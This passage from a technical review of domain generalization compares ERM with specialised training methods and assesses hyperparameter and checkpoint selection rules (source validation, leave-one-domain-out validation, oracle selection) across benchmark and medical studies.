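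The comparison with published results also favours ERM because some of the earlier work used ResNet-18, a smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that moving ERM from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raises the overall average by 3.7 points. That average includes the two MNIST datasets, which use neither network. On the five real datasets alone, the gain is 5.3 points. No specialised method in the study has an average gain close to that size. The changes to the training images added about half a point overall, with a gain of 4.6 points on TerraIncognita and losses of around one point on VLCS and Office-Home.

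### Limits and objections

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that no one can prove a method does not outperform ERM without specifying the exact experimental setting, and they leave readers to judge whether theirs is relevant. They acknowledge that stronger implementations of the competing methods might improve on ERM. They also doubt that some of the datasets permit much generalisation, since there may be no reason to expect a network trained only on realistic photographs to recognise cartoons. If so, the methods could perform similarly because they are all close to the best achievable result, or because they are all equally far from it.

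Each method gets 20 trials, but some methods have more hyperparameters to tune than others. ERM needs a learning rate, a batch size, a dropout rate and a weight decay. DANN adds eight more, including the width, depth and number of training steps of its adversary, so 20 trials cover its search space much more thinly, which puts it at a disadvantage. A user with a fixed amount of computing time would face the same problem, so the results are a fair guide to what that user would get, but a poorer guide to what DANN could do after careful tuning by someone who knows it well.

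Smaller searches make this worse. *Moment Alignment* (2025) cuts the number of settings per method from 20 to five to save time and argues that the comparison stays fair because the limit applies to all methods. But five draws from DomainBed's range for IRM have a 40% chance of including no penalty weight below 1, compared with 3% for 20 draws. ERM avoids this risk because it has no penalty weight.

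The same paper disputes the preference for source-only rules. It calls oracle selection more realistic, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without validating it on at least a little target data. This is a reasonable description of many deployments, but DomainBed's oracle uses about 1,240 labelled images per location on TerraIncognita, which is not a small amount. Practitioners who have target labels can also use them to tune ERM, so the argument doesn't justify comparing an oracle-tuned method with a source-validated baseline. *Moment Alignment* avoids this unequal comparison by reporting results under both rules.

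*ERM++* (2023) makes a different criticism, that DomainBed's ERM is too weak a baseline. It keeps DomainBed's default hyperparameters but improves the training procedure. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* summarises the changes as classifier warm-up, controlled fine-tuning and averaging the network's parameters to produce the final model. None of these changes adds a penalty for differences between domains. ERM++ reports a 15% lead over ERM with vision transformers, a newer type of network, and finds that specialised methods work better when built on ERM++ instead of ERM. If better training alone can raise the baseline this much, a specialised method with its own training improvements needs to be compared with ERM using the same improvements.

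Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, accept the DomainBed result and ask why the methods fail. They divide a network into a feature extractor and a classifier, and split the target error into four parts by measuring four errors: the model's error on the sources, the target error of the best classifier that could be trained on the same features with target labels, the target error of a classifier trained on those features from all domains together, and the target error of the actual model. Suppose these are 5%, 12%, 15% and 40%. Then 5 points come from underfitting the sources, 7 from features that do not separate the target's classes, 3 from features that are arranged differently in the target, and 25 from a classifier that relies on patterns specific to the sources. In this made-up case, better features could remove little of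 the error, since a different classifier on the existing features would already reduce it to 15%.

Galstyan and colleagues find that the largest part of the error varies with the method, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and even the length of training. A method therefore has no single weakness that holds for all its settings, which is another reason to treat the method and its tuning together. On Colored MNIST, most methods make the features of the source domains indistinguishable, but this does not extend to the target. On Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, stronger invariance lowers the quality of the features on unseen hospitals. They also prove that a model with no source error has no target error either, provided that the features of each class have the same distribution in all domains, including the target. With only source data, one can check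 this condition across the source domains but not for the target.

### Results from 2025 and 2026 without target tuning

The one-point limit on gains over ERM no longer holds for newer methods, at least in the comparison in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which uses source validation and ResNet-50 on PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. ERM averages 59.8%, Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across source domains, reaches 60.8%, and SAGM reaches 61.9%. SAGM leads ERM on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Because SAGM is a baseline in that paper, the researchers had no obvious reason to overstate its results.

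The older methods look worse in this comparison than they did in DomainBed. On the same four datasets, with the same rule and the same type of network, CORAL's average falls from 61.0% in DomainBed to 58.1% in the 2026 comparison, DANN's from 58.6% to 52.2%, and IRM's from 57.3% to 52.2%. ERM averages 59.8% in both. CORAL therefore goes from 1.2 points above ERM to 1.7 below it, a change larger than most of the leads in such tables. Less thorough tuning could produce this pattern, because it would hurt methods with extra hyperparameters and leave ERM almost unaffected. Whatever the cause, a lead of one or two points over a competing method depends heavily on how carefully someone ran that method.

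In the same 2026 paper, ERM with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, averages 61.9%, the same as SAGM with ResNet-50. The newer network raises ERM's score by 5.6 points on Office-Home and 5.7 on DomainNet but lowers it by 5.2 on TerraIncognita. As in DomainBed's own test of network size, the choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of method.

In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, Gupta and Sethi (2026) report a re-run in which the specialised method does worse than ERM. The method rescales each source domain's features by a learned number during training and adds several penalties. They compared ERM, the full method and four variants on four datasets, using each domain as the target in turn and four random seeds, for 384 runs in total. They fixed all hyperparameters and selected only the checkpoint, by mean accuracy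 on the source validation sets.

ERM scored higher on all four datasets, by 1.0 points on PACS, 0.8 on VLCS, 1.7 on Office-Home and 3.0 on TerraIncognita, an average of 1.61 points. Gupta and Sethi do not claim a real difference, because their main test treats each dataset as one observation and cannot produce a p-value below 0.125 with only four datasets. They conclude that the specialised method shows no advantage.

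One variant keeps the method's training code but switches off all the penalties and holds the scaling constant. It averages 1.65 points below ERM, practically the same as the full method. So the ideas behind the method appear to have made almost no difference on average, and the loss seems to come from the way the code runs. Each update passes data through the network six times where ERM does so once, which changes the batch normalisation statistics, and the code also limits the size of the gradients. Gupta and Sethi found further faults, including a penalty that was always zero because of a programming error. The study is therefore weak evidence about specialised methods in general, but much better evidence about implementation, since details that a paper might not even mention lowered the average score by more than CORAL raised it in DomainBed.

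How much of the network a study trains can also affect how methods compare. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) first keeps the pretrained network fixed, so that differences between methods come from the training objective and not from better features. With the network fixed, it reports average improvements of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. It then fine-tunes an entire ResNet-18 with PACS photos as the target, where the new method reaches 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photos are the easiest PACS domain, and ERM already reached 93.2% on them with the fixed network, so no method had much room to improve. Sketches would be a harder test, since ERM with the fixed network gets only 37.6% on them. Fine-tuned ERM in DomainBed, with the larger ResNet-50, gets 79.3% on the same domain.

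## Experiments that test leave-one-domain-out validation as a rule

In DomainBed, ERM had a lower average target accuracy under leave-one-domain-out validation than under source validation. However, that study mainly compared training methods, and it combined the results from withheld domains only by averaging them. Zaveri keeps the training method fixed and varies the selection rule. His scores are also higher for settings that do well on every withheld domain, which seems sensible for a model that will be used on a new domain.

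### Giving the worst domain more weight

The first experiment uses PACS and Multi-Domain Sentiment, a set of 8,000 positive and negative reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. Each domain is the target in turn, which leaves three sources. Leave-one-domain-out validation therefore gives every hyperparameter setting three accuracies, A₁, A₂ and A₃. The mean-minimum score is

(1 − λ) · mean(A₁, A₂, A₃) + λ · min(A₁, A₂, A₃).

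Zaveri sets λ to 0.5. The worst domain also counts in the mean, so it carries two-thirds of the total weight and the other two carry one-sixth each. All accuracies in the study are balanced, meaning they average the accuracy on each class.

A rule could fail because the search never finds settings that score well on it, so Zaveri tests the mean-minimum score and ordinary source validation with two search methods each. Random search draws 100 settings independently. Particle swarm optimization starts with ten settings and moves each one nine times, towards the best setting it has reached so far and the best its neighbours have reached, so this method also tries 100. He repeats every search ten times.

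Under particle swarm, the mean-minimum score changed target accuracy relative to source validation by −0.121 points on PACS (95% interval −1.025 to +0.828) and by −0.344 points on the reviews (−0.651 to −0.045). Under random search, the published averages differ by −0.505 and −0.399 points, respectively. The PACS result under particle swarm is compatible with a small gain or a small loss. The loss on the reviews is small but fairly consistent, appearing in nine of the ten particle-swarm repetitions. The extra weight on the worst source made almost no difference to accuracy on the worst target, which averaged 79.85% with both scores on the reviews, and 52.9% with source validation and 53.0% with the mean-minimum score on PACS.

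Particle swarm found settings with higher source scores than random search did, on both datasets and for both kinds of score. A weak search is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Zaveri cannot show that particle swarm found the best possible settings. After seeing these results, he also tried λ = 0.25, which gave +0.310 points on PACS, mostly from sketches, and −0.408 on the reviews.

### A rule developed on eight targets

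In the second experiment, Zaveri compared the rules on the same 64 settings. He trained all 64 on the sources of each VLCS and Office-Home task and measured them on the target, for eight targets in total, so he could calculate how far each rule's choice fell below the best of the 64. The average shortfall was 0.943 points for source validation, 1.161 for the average minus the standard deviation across withheld domains, and 2.063 for the plain average over withheld domains, which is the standard leave-one-domain-out rule.

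The median candidate scored between 2.8 and 9.5 points below the best, depending on the target, so source validation avoided most of the possible loss. Its true shortfall is probably less than 0.943 points, because the highest of 64 measured accuracies is partly due to luck.

Zaveri used these target results to design a two-step rule. It keeps the 16 settings with the best source validation accuracy, then chooses the one with the highest mean-minus-deviation score. For m source domains, where Aₑ is the accuracy on withheld domain e and Ā is the mean of the m accuracies, the score is

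R = Ā − √( (1/m) Σ (Aₑ − Ā)² ).

He calculates R separately for each of several training seeds (the numbers that fix the random parts of a run) and averages the results. Suppose three settings have passed the first step, with one seed each:

| Setting | Accuracy on the three withheld domains | Mean | Mean-minimum (λ = 0.5) | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 70, 60 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 61.8 |
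| B | 70, 68, 66 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| C | 90, 68, 66 | 74.7 | 70.3 | 63.8 |

The rule ranks B above A because B's accuracy is more even across domains, as intended. But it also ranks B above C, although C is at least as good on every domain and 20 points better on one. Raising a domain's accuracy lowers R whenever that accuracy is already more than one standard deviation above the mean, but it never lowers the mean-minimum score.

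### Fourteen new targets

Zaveri then tested the rule, without changing it further, on the four TerraIncognita locations and on ten domains of SVIRO, a set of synthetic images of rear seats in different car models. For each setting the rule selected, he trained five models on all the sources and compared them with five models trained with the setting chosen by source validation, using the same five seeds for both.

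The rule gained 0.444 points on TerraIncognita, with two wins and two losses, and lost 0.251 points on SVIRO, with three wins and seven losses. Weighting the two datasets equally, the average effect was +0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The combined count of five wins and nine losses is not evidence of harm, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time if wins and losses were equally likely.

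The interval includes a gain of 0.96 points, which would be slightly larger than CORAL's lead over ERM in DomainBed under source validation, so the rule could be useful. It also includes a loss of about 0.7 points, so it does not show that the two rules are equally good. It does make a large average benefit, such as two points, implausible for these datasets and this way of training. Zaveri obtained the interval by resampling targets within the two datasets, so it is weak evidence about a third dataset, and the targets are not fully independent because they share sources.

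The sign of the average effect depends on how the targets are weighted. If all 14 count equally, the average is −0.05 points. Ten of the 14 effects are less than 0.7 points from zero, and the largest are +2.725 at one camera location and −4.272 on the BMW X5. Without that camera location, the average is about −0.28 points, and without the X5 it is about +0.32.

In all 14 cases, the rule chose a setting with a higher mean-minus-deviation score than source validation's choice, but only five of these settings did better on the target. The rule's choice could not have scored lower, because source validation's choice is always among the 16 settings that the second step picks from.

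The test conditions were not ideal. Zaveri trained only the last part of a ResNet-18, for 200 updates. With source validation, balanced accuracy on TerraIncognita was only 20% to 31%, while seven of the ten SVIRO targets were already above 95% and had little room for improvement. A rule might do better with fully trained networks, and Zaveri does not claim otherwise.

### Nine alternatives and the effect of the seed

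After the results were known, Zaveri compared source validation with nine other rules on all four image datasets. All nine use the mean-minus-deviation score. Some change the length of the shortlist, some limit how much source validation accuracy a setting may give up, and some subtract the amount given up from the score.

| Rule | Effect against source validation (pp) | 95% interval | Wins, ties, losses |
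|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist of 2 | −0.236 | −0.791 to +0.339 | 5, 11, 6 |
| Shortlist of 4 | −0.205 | −0.822 to +0.447 | 7, 6, 9 |
| Shortlist of 8 | −0.371 | −1.005 to +0.280 | 8, 4, 10 |
| Shortlist of 16 (the frozen rule) | +0.086 | −0.396 to +0.593 | 9, 0, 13 |
| Sacrifice of at most 0.5 points | −0.465 | −1.051 to +0.118 | 6, 5, 11 |
| Sacrifice of at most 1 point | −0.041 | −0.515 to +0.481 | 7, 1, 14 |
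| Sacrifice subtracted once | +0.062 | −0.355 to +0.543 | 7, 5, 10 |
| Sacrifice subtracted twice | −0.276 | −0.903 to +0.401 | 7, 5, 10 |
| Sacrifice and seed variability subtracted | −0.169 | −0.744 to +0.424 | 5, 6, 11 |

All nine rules lose on more targets than they win on. The frozen rule has the best average, but it gained only about 0.08 points even on VLCS and Office-Home, the datasets Zaveri had used to design it. He also tried choosing the best rule on three datasets and applying it to the fourth. This averaged 0.425 points lower than always using source validation, which he decided to keep.

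The shortlist of eight shows that a repair made after the fact can mislead. On the 14 new targets, the frozen rule won five of the eight times its choice ranked second to eighth by source validation, and lost all six times its choice ranked ninth to sixteenth. The shorter list still did worse across the four datasets. It replaces the six losing choices with other settings, which can also lose.

Differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to measure here. When Zaveri retrained the same setting with different seeds, target accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.25 points on TerraIncognita and 1.17 on SVIRO. If the runs were independent, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points on TerraIncognita and 0.7 on SVIRO. On 11 of the 14 new targets, the frozen rule's choice beat source validation's choice with some seeds and lost to it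 with others.

The study does not test the standard leave-one-domain-out rule on new targets, because none of the nine alternatives is the plain average over withheld domains. The evidence against that rule is DomainBed's averages and the rule's larger shortfall on the eight development targets.

### Why withholding domains can lead to a worse choice

A model trained with one source withheld learns from fewer domains than the final model. On TerraIncognita, it sees two locations instead of three, and the best amount of regularisation for two may be wrong for three. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) write that the test part of a validation split should resemble the new cases, and the training part should represent the whole dataset used for the final model. With three sources, withholding one makes the test part more like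 the new cases but the training part less representative of the whole dataset, while source validation does the reverse.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes how holding out a single example can also distort the choice more directly. Removing a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training set. A heavily regularised model predicts little more than that share, so it gives a held-out positive a lower score than a held-out negative. Validation then favours weaker regularisation, whether or not it improves predictions on new data. Holding out a whole domain could have a similar effect when class proportions differ between domains.

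The score is also noisy. If accuracies across domains were normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from three domains would typically be off by about half its value, and one calculated from nine by about a quarter. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours settings that scored well by chance.

Reducing the noise takes more training runs, and leave-one-domain-out validation already needs many. For each new target, source validation took 192 runs (64 settings with three seeds). Scoring just the 16 shortlisted settings on withheld domains added 144 runs per target on TerraIncognita and 432 on SVIRO. Over all 14 targets, this came to 4,896 extra runs, compared with 2,688 for source validation. That computing time could instead be used to try more settings or repeat source validation with more seeds. Zaveri did not compare the rules with equal computing time.

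More computing time would not help if the shifts between source domains are unlike the shift to the target domain. Zaveri's experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from the noise or from the loss of a training domain.

### Choosing a model and estimating its accuracy

Standard advice in medicine and ecology is to withhold whole hospitals or regions from training, mostly to estimate how accurate a model will be somewhere new. A method can estimate accuracy well without being good at choosing between models, so these results don't necessarily conflict with that advice.

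*Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) shows how much estimating a model's error and choosing between models can differ as tasks, even without any shift. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and uses each part in turn to test a model trained on the others. For squared error, the estimate consists of the noise in the outcomes, which is the same for every model, plus the model's excess error, plus a cross term. With n examples, the random error in the noise part shrinks as n^(−1/2), the excess error as n^(−2γ) and the cross term as n^(−1/2−γ), where γ lies between 1/4 and 1/2 and measures how fast the model learns.

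For n = 10,000 and γ = 1/3, with all constants set to 1, the three sizes are 0.010, 0.0022 and 0.0005. Noise therefore dominates the estimate for any single model, but it cancels when two models are compared on the same examples. In a simulation with 1,600 examples, the cross-validated errors of two methods had almost the same distribution over 1,000 repetitions, but the difference between their errors consistently identified the better method.

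The cancellation does not help when candidates are very close. At γ = 1/2, the excess error and the cross term shrink at the same rate, so the chance of choosing the wrong candidate may not fall to zero as the amount of data grows. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes this problem for a choice between the best parametric model and one that overfits slightly.

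In Zaveri's first experiment, withholding domains gave a closer estimate of target accuracy on both PACS and the reviews but did not lead to better choices of settings on either. Under particle swarm, the settings selected on PACS had an average source validation accuracy of 94.4% and a target accuracy of 73.5%, so the estimate was 21 points too high. The settings selected by the mean-minimum score, which withholds domains, had an average score of 65.6% and a target accuracy of 73.4%, so that estimate was 8 points too low. On the reviews, the source validation estimate was 4.7 points too high and the mean-minimum estimate was 3.2 points too low.

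### Withheld hospitals and withheld forests

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested the estimates most thoroughly, in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They collected 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of model to detect 17 diagnostic labels. They used each source as the test set once. On the other four, they estimated accuracy both with random folds of the pooled data and by withholding one source at a time.

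Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the labels, random folds overestimated the AUC on the new source by 0.040 to 0.112, depending on the model. With withheld sources, the average error was between −0.030 and +0.004, but individual estimates usually varied more than with random folds. For the residual network, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.137 around an average of −0.006, so an estimate for one new hospital could be far off. Even so, the overall error, which combines bias and spread, was lower with withheld sources in all eight comparisons (four models and two ways of averaging over the labels).

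Leinonen and colleagues expect leave-one-source-out validation to underestimate performance slightly, because the final model trains on one more source than the models used for the estimate. Adding folds cannot remove this bias without data from new sources.

Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues (2018), in *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models*, found a larger gap between random and spatial validation when predicting a fungal disease at 926 tree locations in northern Spain. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.699 when they withheld whole geographical clusters, and its AUC was 0.213 higher with random folds. Neighbouring trees resemble each other, so random folds test a model on near-copies of its training data. Schratz and colleagues recommend using spatial clusters to tune hyperparameters too. The difference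 between the two estimates does not show which settings do best in a new area, so that advice needs separate support.

*The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) tests a model that uses people's IQ to predict how much they move in a brain scanner. With random folds, the model's R² was positive, meaning it did better than predicting the average, but when each of the 19 sites was withheld in turn, R² was negative at every site. Part of the failure comes from differences in average movement between sites, so IQ and movement could still be related within a site.

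Medical statisticians call the procedure internal-external validation. *Developing clinical prediction models* says the final model should still be trained on data from all patients, as in the leave-one-domain-out rule. The method can also be used to select models when there are enough clusters. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a comparison of modelling strategies for heart failure that used 871,687 people from 225 general practices. An average over that many practices is a much more reliable basis for choosing a model than an average over three drawing styles.

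Researchers need two layers of validation to both choose a model or its settings and get an unbiased estimate of its performance. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* divides Norwegian patients into five clusters: four health regions and the private hospitals. In each round, it tunes one of its models on four clusters and tests it on the fifth. If the settings had been chosen by their scores on the withheld clusters, those scores would tend to be too high.

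### A separate domain for validation

A researcher can reserve one domain for selection, as the VisDA organisers did, instead of withholding each source domain in turn. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) calls this out-of-distribution (OoD) validation and states its assumption that models that generalise well to the validation domain will also generalise well to the test domain. This is, in effect, a single round of leave-one-domain-out validation. It needs only one training run per setting, but the choice depends on one domain, and the final model isn't trained on that domain unless the researcher retrains with it.

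Ellenbach, Boulesteix and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Outcome Prediction Across Data Sources Through Robust Parameter Tuning*, tested tuning on an outside dataset, using 15 gene-expression datasets to predict patients' sex from 2,500 genes. They trained on one dataset, tuned on a second and tested on the other 13 combined, for all 210 ordered pairs. When the tuning sets were the same size, tuning on the outside dataset gave nearly the same AUC as tuning on held-out data from the training source. In a more practical comparison, they trained on the whole first dataset and tuned either on the whole second dataset or by cross-validation within the first. Outside tuning was then clearly better for lasso regression and one version of boosting, but made no noteworthy difference for the other methods.

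A more cautious variant uses the outside dataset only to choose a number, c, from 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2. Cross-validation on the training source finds the lowest error, and the procedure then takes the simplest model whose error is below c times that minimum (with a cap for models that predict poorly). The rationale is that strong relationships in the data are more likely to hold everywhere than weak ones, so a model that slightly underfits its source may predict better on other sources. For most methods, this variant did as well as full outside tuning or better.

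The outside dataset used for tuning cannot also measure how well the tuned model will do elsewhere. Ellenbach and colleagues found that it gave much too high an AUC, even when they tuned on one part of it and tested on another. They conclude that the tuned settings had adapted to that source. Pooling may also explain some of the gap. They calculated the comparison AUC on 13 pooled datasets, and pooling can lower an AUC when a model's scores are systematically higher in some datasets than in others.

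*Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, a paper on a model for patients with a brain haemorrhage, warns that measured performance can depend heavily on the validation data and recommends using each cluster in turn for validation. Selecting a model on a single validation domain is just as risky, because that domain may not be typical and there is no way to check.

### Does a larger number of source domains help?

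If noise from having few domains were the main problem, withholding a domain for validation should work better when there are more domains. Zaveri's results show the opposite pattern, with a gain of 0.444 points with three sources on TerraIncognita and a loss of 0.251 with nine on SVIRO. But the datasets also differ in their images, difficulty and room for improvement, so this comparison is almost no evidence about the effect of the number of sources. The Colored MNIST runs with up to 192 source domains used default hyperparameters, so they don't answer the question either.

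A better test would use a single dataset. For a given SVIRO target, one could score the same 64 settings with three, six and nine source cars, always train the final model on all nine, and see whether scoring with more cars leads to better choices of settings. This would still not show how well the available cars represent the next one. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models for cardiovascular risk, similarly notes that withholding each medical centre in turn does not guarantee that a model will work in kinds of care or populations that none of the centres represent.

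## Choosing when to stop: evidence from saved checkpoints

So far, the selection rules have mostly chosen among training runs. Each run also requires a choice of which version of the model to keep, because every update changes it. Researchers can study this choice by saving checkpoints at regular intervals and measuring source and target accuracy at each one. Within each run, they then compare the target accuracy of the checkpoint that a rule picks using only source accuracies with that of the checkpoint that does best on the target. Both checkpoints come from the same network, hyperparameters and random seed, so the difference between them is due only to the stopping point.

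Here is a made-up run with two possible targets:

| Step | Source accuracy | Accuracy on target A | Accuracy on target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.0 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| 2,000 | 92.0 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| 3,000 | 94.0 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| 4,000 | 94.6 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| 5,000 | 94.3 | 63.5 | 63.5 |

Source validation selects the checkpoint from step 4,000. This choice loses 3 points of accuracy on target A, where accuracy peaks at step 2,000, and 1.5 points on target B, where it is still rising at step 5,000. Target accuracy can peak early when later updates mostly teach the network patterns specific to the sources. It can peak late when the network is still learning something that helps on the target but hardly affects source accuracy. Source accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to decide whether to stop sooner or later. It is also nearly flat at the end, where the step 4,000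 checkpoint classifies only six more of the 2,000 validation images correctly than the step 5,000 checkpoint.

### Smartphone activity recognition

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, from September 2026, applies this design in 410,400 training runs. The models use three seconds of motion-sensor readings to recognise whether a person is sitting, standing, walking, running or using stairs. The researchers combined four networks with 13 training objectives (ERM and 12 alternatives), five ways of initialising the network and four architectural options. They ran two kinds of test. In one, the target is a dataset or phone position absent from training, with six such domains. In the other, the people, phones and recording procedure stay the same, and only the phone's position changes, between thigh, shin, upper arm and waist.

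With source selection, no alternative objective significantly beat ERM across datasets, and several did significantly worse. The best alternative, ERM++, beat ERM by 0.8 points, which was not significant. Across body positions, no objective differed significantly from ERM. These results agree with DomainBed's, which came from a very different kind of data.

Combining a new objective with a new initialisation or architecture helped more. For the ten best combinations at each level, the study reports these average gains over plain ERM, in percentage points:

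| Components changed | Across datasets, source selection | Across datasets, oracle | Across positions, source selection | Across positions, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +0.82 | +1.42 | +1.38 | +3.35 |
| Two | +2.53 | +3.53 | +2.14 | +6.48 |
| Three | +2.31 | +4.31 | +2.00 | +7.61 |

The oracle picks the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy from the 100 or so in each run. With three components changed, source selection recovers about 53% of the oracle's gain across datasets and 26% across body positions. The larger loss across positions is consistent with a larger shift. A simple classifier could tell two body positions apart more easily than two datasets, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). The choice of checkpoint can also determine whether a network beats ERM. Across datasets, ResNet-SE-5 averages 1.03 points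 below ERM with source selection and 2.80 points above it with the oracle.

The study does not specify whether its ERM baseline also gets oracle checkpoints. If ERM keeps its source-selected checkpoint, the lead over ERM in the oracle columns is too large, because ERM would gain from the oracle too. If that gain were 1.5 points, for example, the lead of 4.31 points would shrink to 2.81. The loss from source selection is less ambiguous. With three components changed, the oracle's checkpoints are at least 2.0 points better than the source-selected ones across datasets and 5.6 points better across positions. If the baseline did use the oracle, these differences would be larger by whatever ERM gained.

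The same study includes a table of the ten best combinations. The researchers chose the checkpoints and hyperparameters with source data but ranked the finished combinations by target accuracy, so they still used the target to select methods. The top entry across datasets combines ERM++ with DDG, a module that builds new convolution filters for each input, and reaches 70.5%, 2.9 points above ERM. However, of the 259 combinations besides plain ERM, only 49 beat it across datasets. Someone with only source data would have to choose by source accuracy and could easily pick one of the 210 that don't beat ERM. Across positions, 229 combinations beat ERM, so the finding that such changes help there depends much less on the ranking.

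The checkpoint comparison may have the same problem, since the researchers justify their choice of ten combinations by citing gains in target accuracy. If they picked the ten by target accuracy, the 53% and 26% describe combinations whose source-selected checkpoints happened to do well, and source selection may recover less for a typical combination.

### An oracle that can stop anywhere

DomainBed's oracle can use only the last checkpoint of each run. In the made-up run with target A, the last checkpoint scores 63.5%, the checkpoint chosen by source validation scores 65.0% and the best checkpoint scores 68.0%. The oracle gap for this run is −1.5 points if the oracle is limited to the last checkpoint and +3.0 points if it can use any checkpoint. A gap from the activity-recognition study can't be compared directly with DomainBed's average of about two points.

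An oracle that can stop anywhere adjusts the length of training to each target, but it also benefits from brief swings in accuracy. Suppose target accuracy varies randomly around a constant level, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 100 independent checkpoints would then be about 2.5 points above that level on average, even though the model was not improving. In a search over 20 hyperparameter settings, the best of the 20 final checkpoints would be about 1.9 points above average, and the best of all 2,000 checkpoints about 3.4. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the actual advantage is smaller.

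Some of these swings are measurement error. An oracle that uses the same target examples to pick the checkpoint and report its accuracy also benefits from this error, and that part of its gain would disappear on new target examples. The rest of the gain is real, since the model does classify the target better at that step, but source data may not show it.

This affects how to read the oracle scores in the table, which rise with every added component. The researchers take the rise as evidence of potential that source selection misses. But a component would also raise the oracle score if it only made target accuracy vary more from step to step, without improving the average checkpoint. The published averages cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

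Using target labels to decide when to stop training distorts results most when a correlation reverses in the target domain. On the Colored MNIST domain where colour agrees with the label in 10% of cases, ERM scores 28.7% with DomainBed's oracle. If the oracle allowed any checkpoint to be selected, the untrained network could be chosen, and it would score about 50% if it gave every image the same label. ERM's score would then rise by more than 20 points without any training.

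Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, tracked validation and test accuracy during training for IRM, VREx and CORAL and found that checkpoints with high validation accuracy did badly on the test domain. They attribute this to the validation set, which contains the same misleading correlation as the training data, so they change the validation set without using target data. They train a network to predict which source domain an image came from, given its label, so that it learns features whose link with the label varies between domains. They then pair each validation image with one that is similar in these features but has a different label.

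If the balancing works perfectly on Colored MNIST, every red image with one label has a red partner with the other label. A model that uses only colour then scores 50% on the balanced validation set, while one that uses only shape still scores 75%, so source validation selects the shape model. With both the training batches and the validation set balanced, ERM reaches 69.7% on the hardest domain and 71.2% on average, compared with 10.0% and 51.5% for DomainBed's source-validated ERM. These results combine both changes, so they do not isolate the effect of the balanced validation set. The method also assumes that a feature whose link with the label varies across the sources will be unreliable in the target, which source data cannot confirm.

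### Choosing among nearly equal checkpoints

Late in a run, several checkpoints often have almost the same source accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested whether other measurements on source data can help choose among them. They trained ERM, CORAL, Group DRO, IRM and VREx on PACS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, with nine runs for each method and target. This gave 540 runs with 51 checkpoints each, from step 0 to step 5,000.

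Their rule keeps every checkpoint within 0.5 points of the run's best source accuracy, then ranks them by negative log-likelihood and calibration error, both measured on the source validation data. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns each of a set of images an 80% probability of showing a dog, about 80% of them do.

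The rule rescales each measurement so the best eligible checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and picks the checkpoint whose larger score is smallest. Suppose three eligible checkpoints have negative log-likelihoods of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22 and calibration errors of 3.0, 2.0 and 2.8. Their rescaled scores are (1, 1), (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.8), so the rule picks the second checkpoint, which does fairly well on both measurements.

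Liu and colleagues chose the two measurements and the 0.5-point limit using source data from PACS, then tested the rule on the 360 runs from the other two datasets. Target accuracy was on average 0.21 points higher than when picking the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. Calibration error and negative log-likelihood on the target both fell, with intervals that exclude zero. So the rule improved the model's probabilities, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. On PACS, average target accuracy fell by 0.17 points.

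Individual runs varied a lot around these averages. In 149 of the 540 runs, only one checkpoint was within the limit, so there was nothing to choose. The rule changed the choice in 264 of the other 391 runs. Of these changes, 118 lowered target accuracy, 76 of them by at least one point.

Source accuracy was almost no help in ranking the eligible checkpoints by target accuracy. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For these checkpoints, the rank correlation between source and target accuracy averaged −0.05 on Office-Home, +0.14 on PACS and +0.07 on TerraIncognita. A lead of a few tenths of a point on the sources is therefore very weak evidence that a checkpoint is better on the target.

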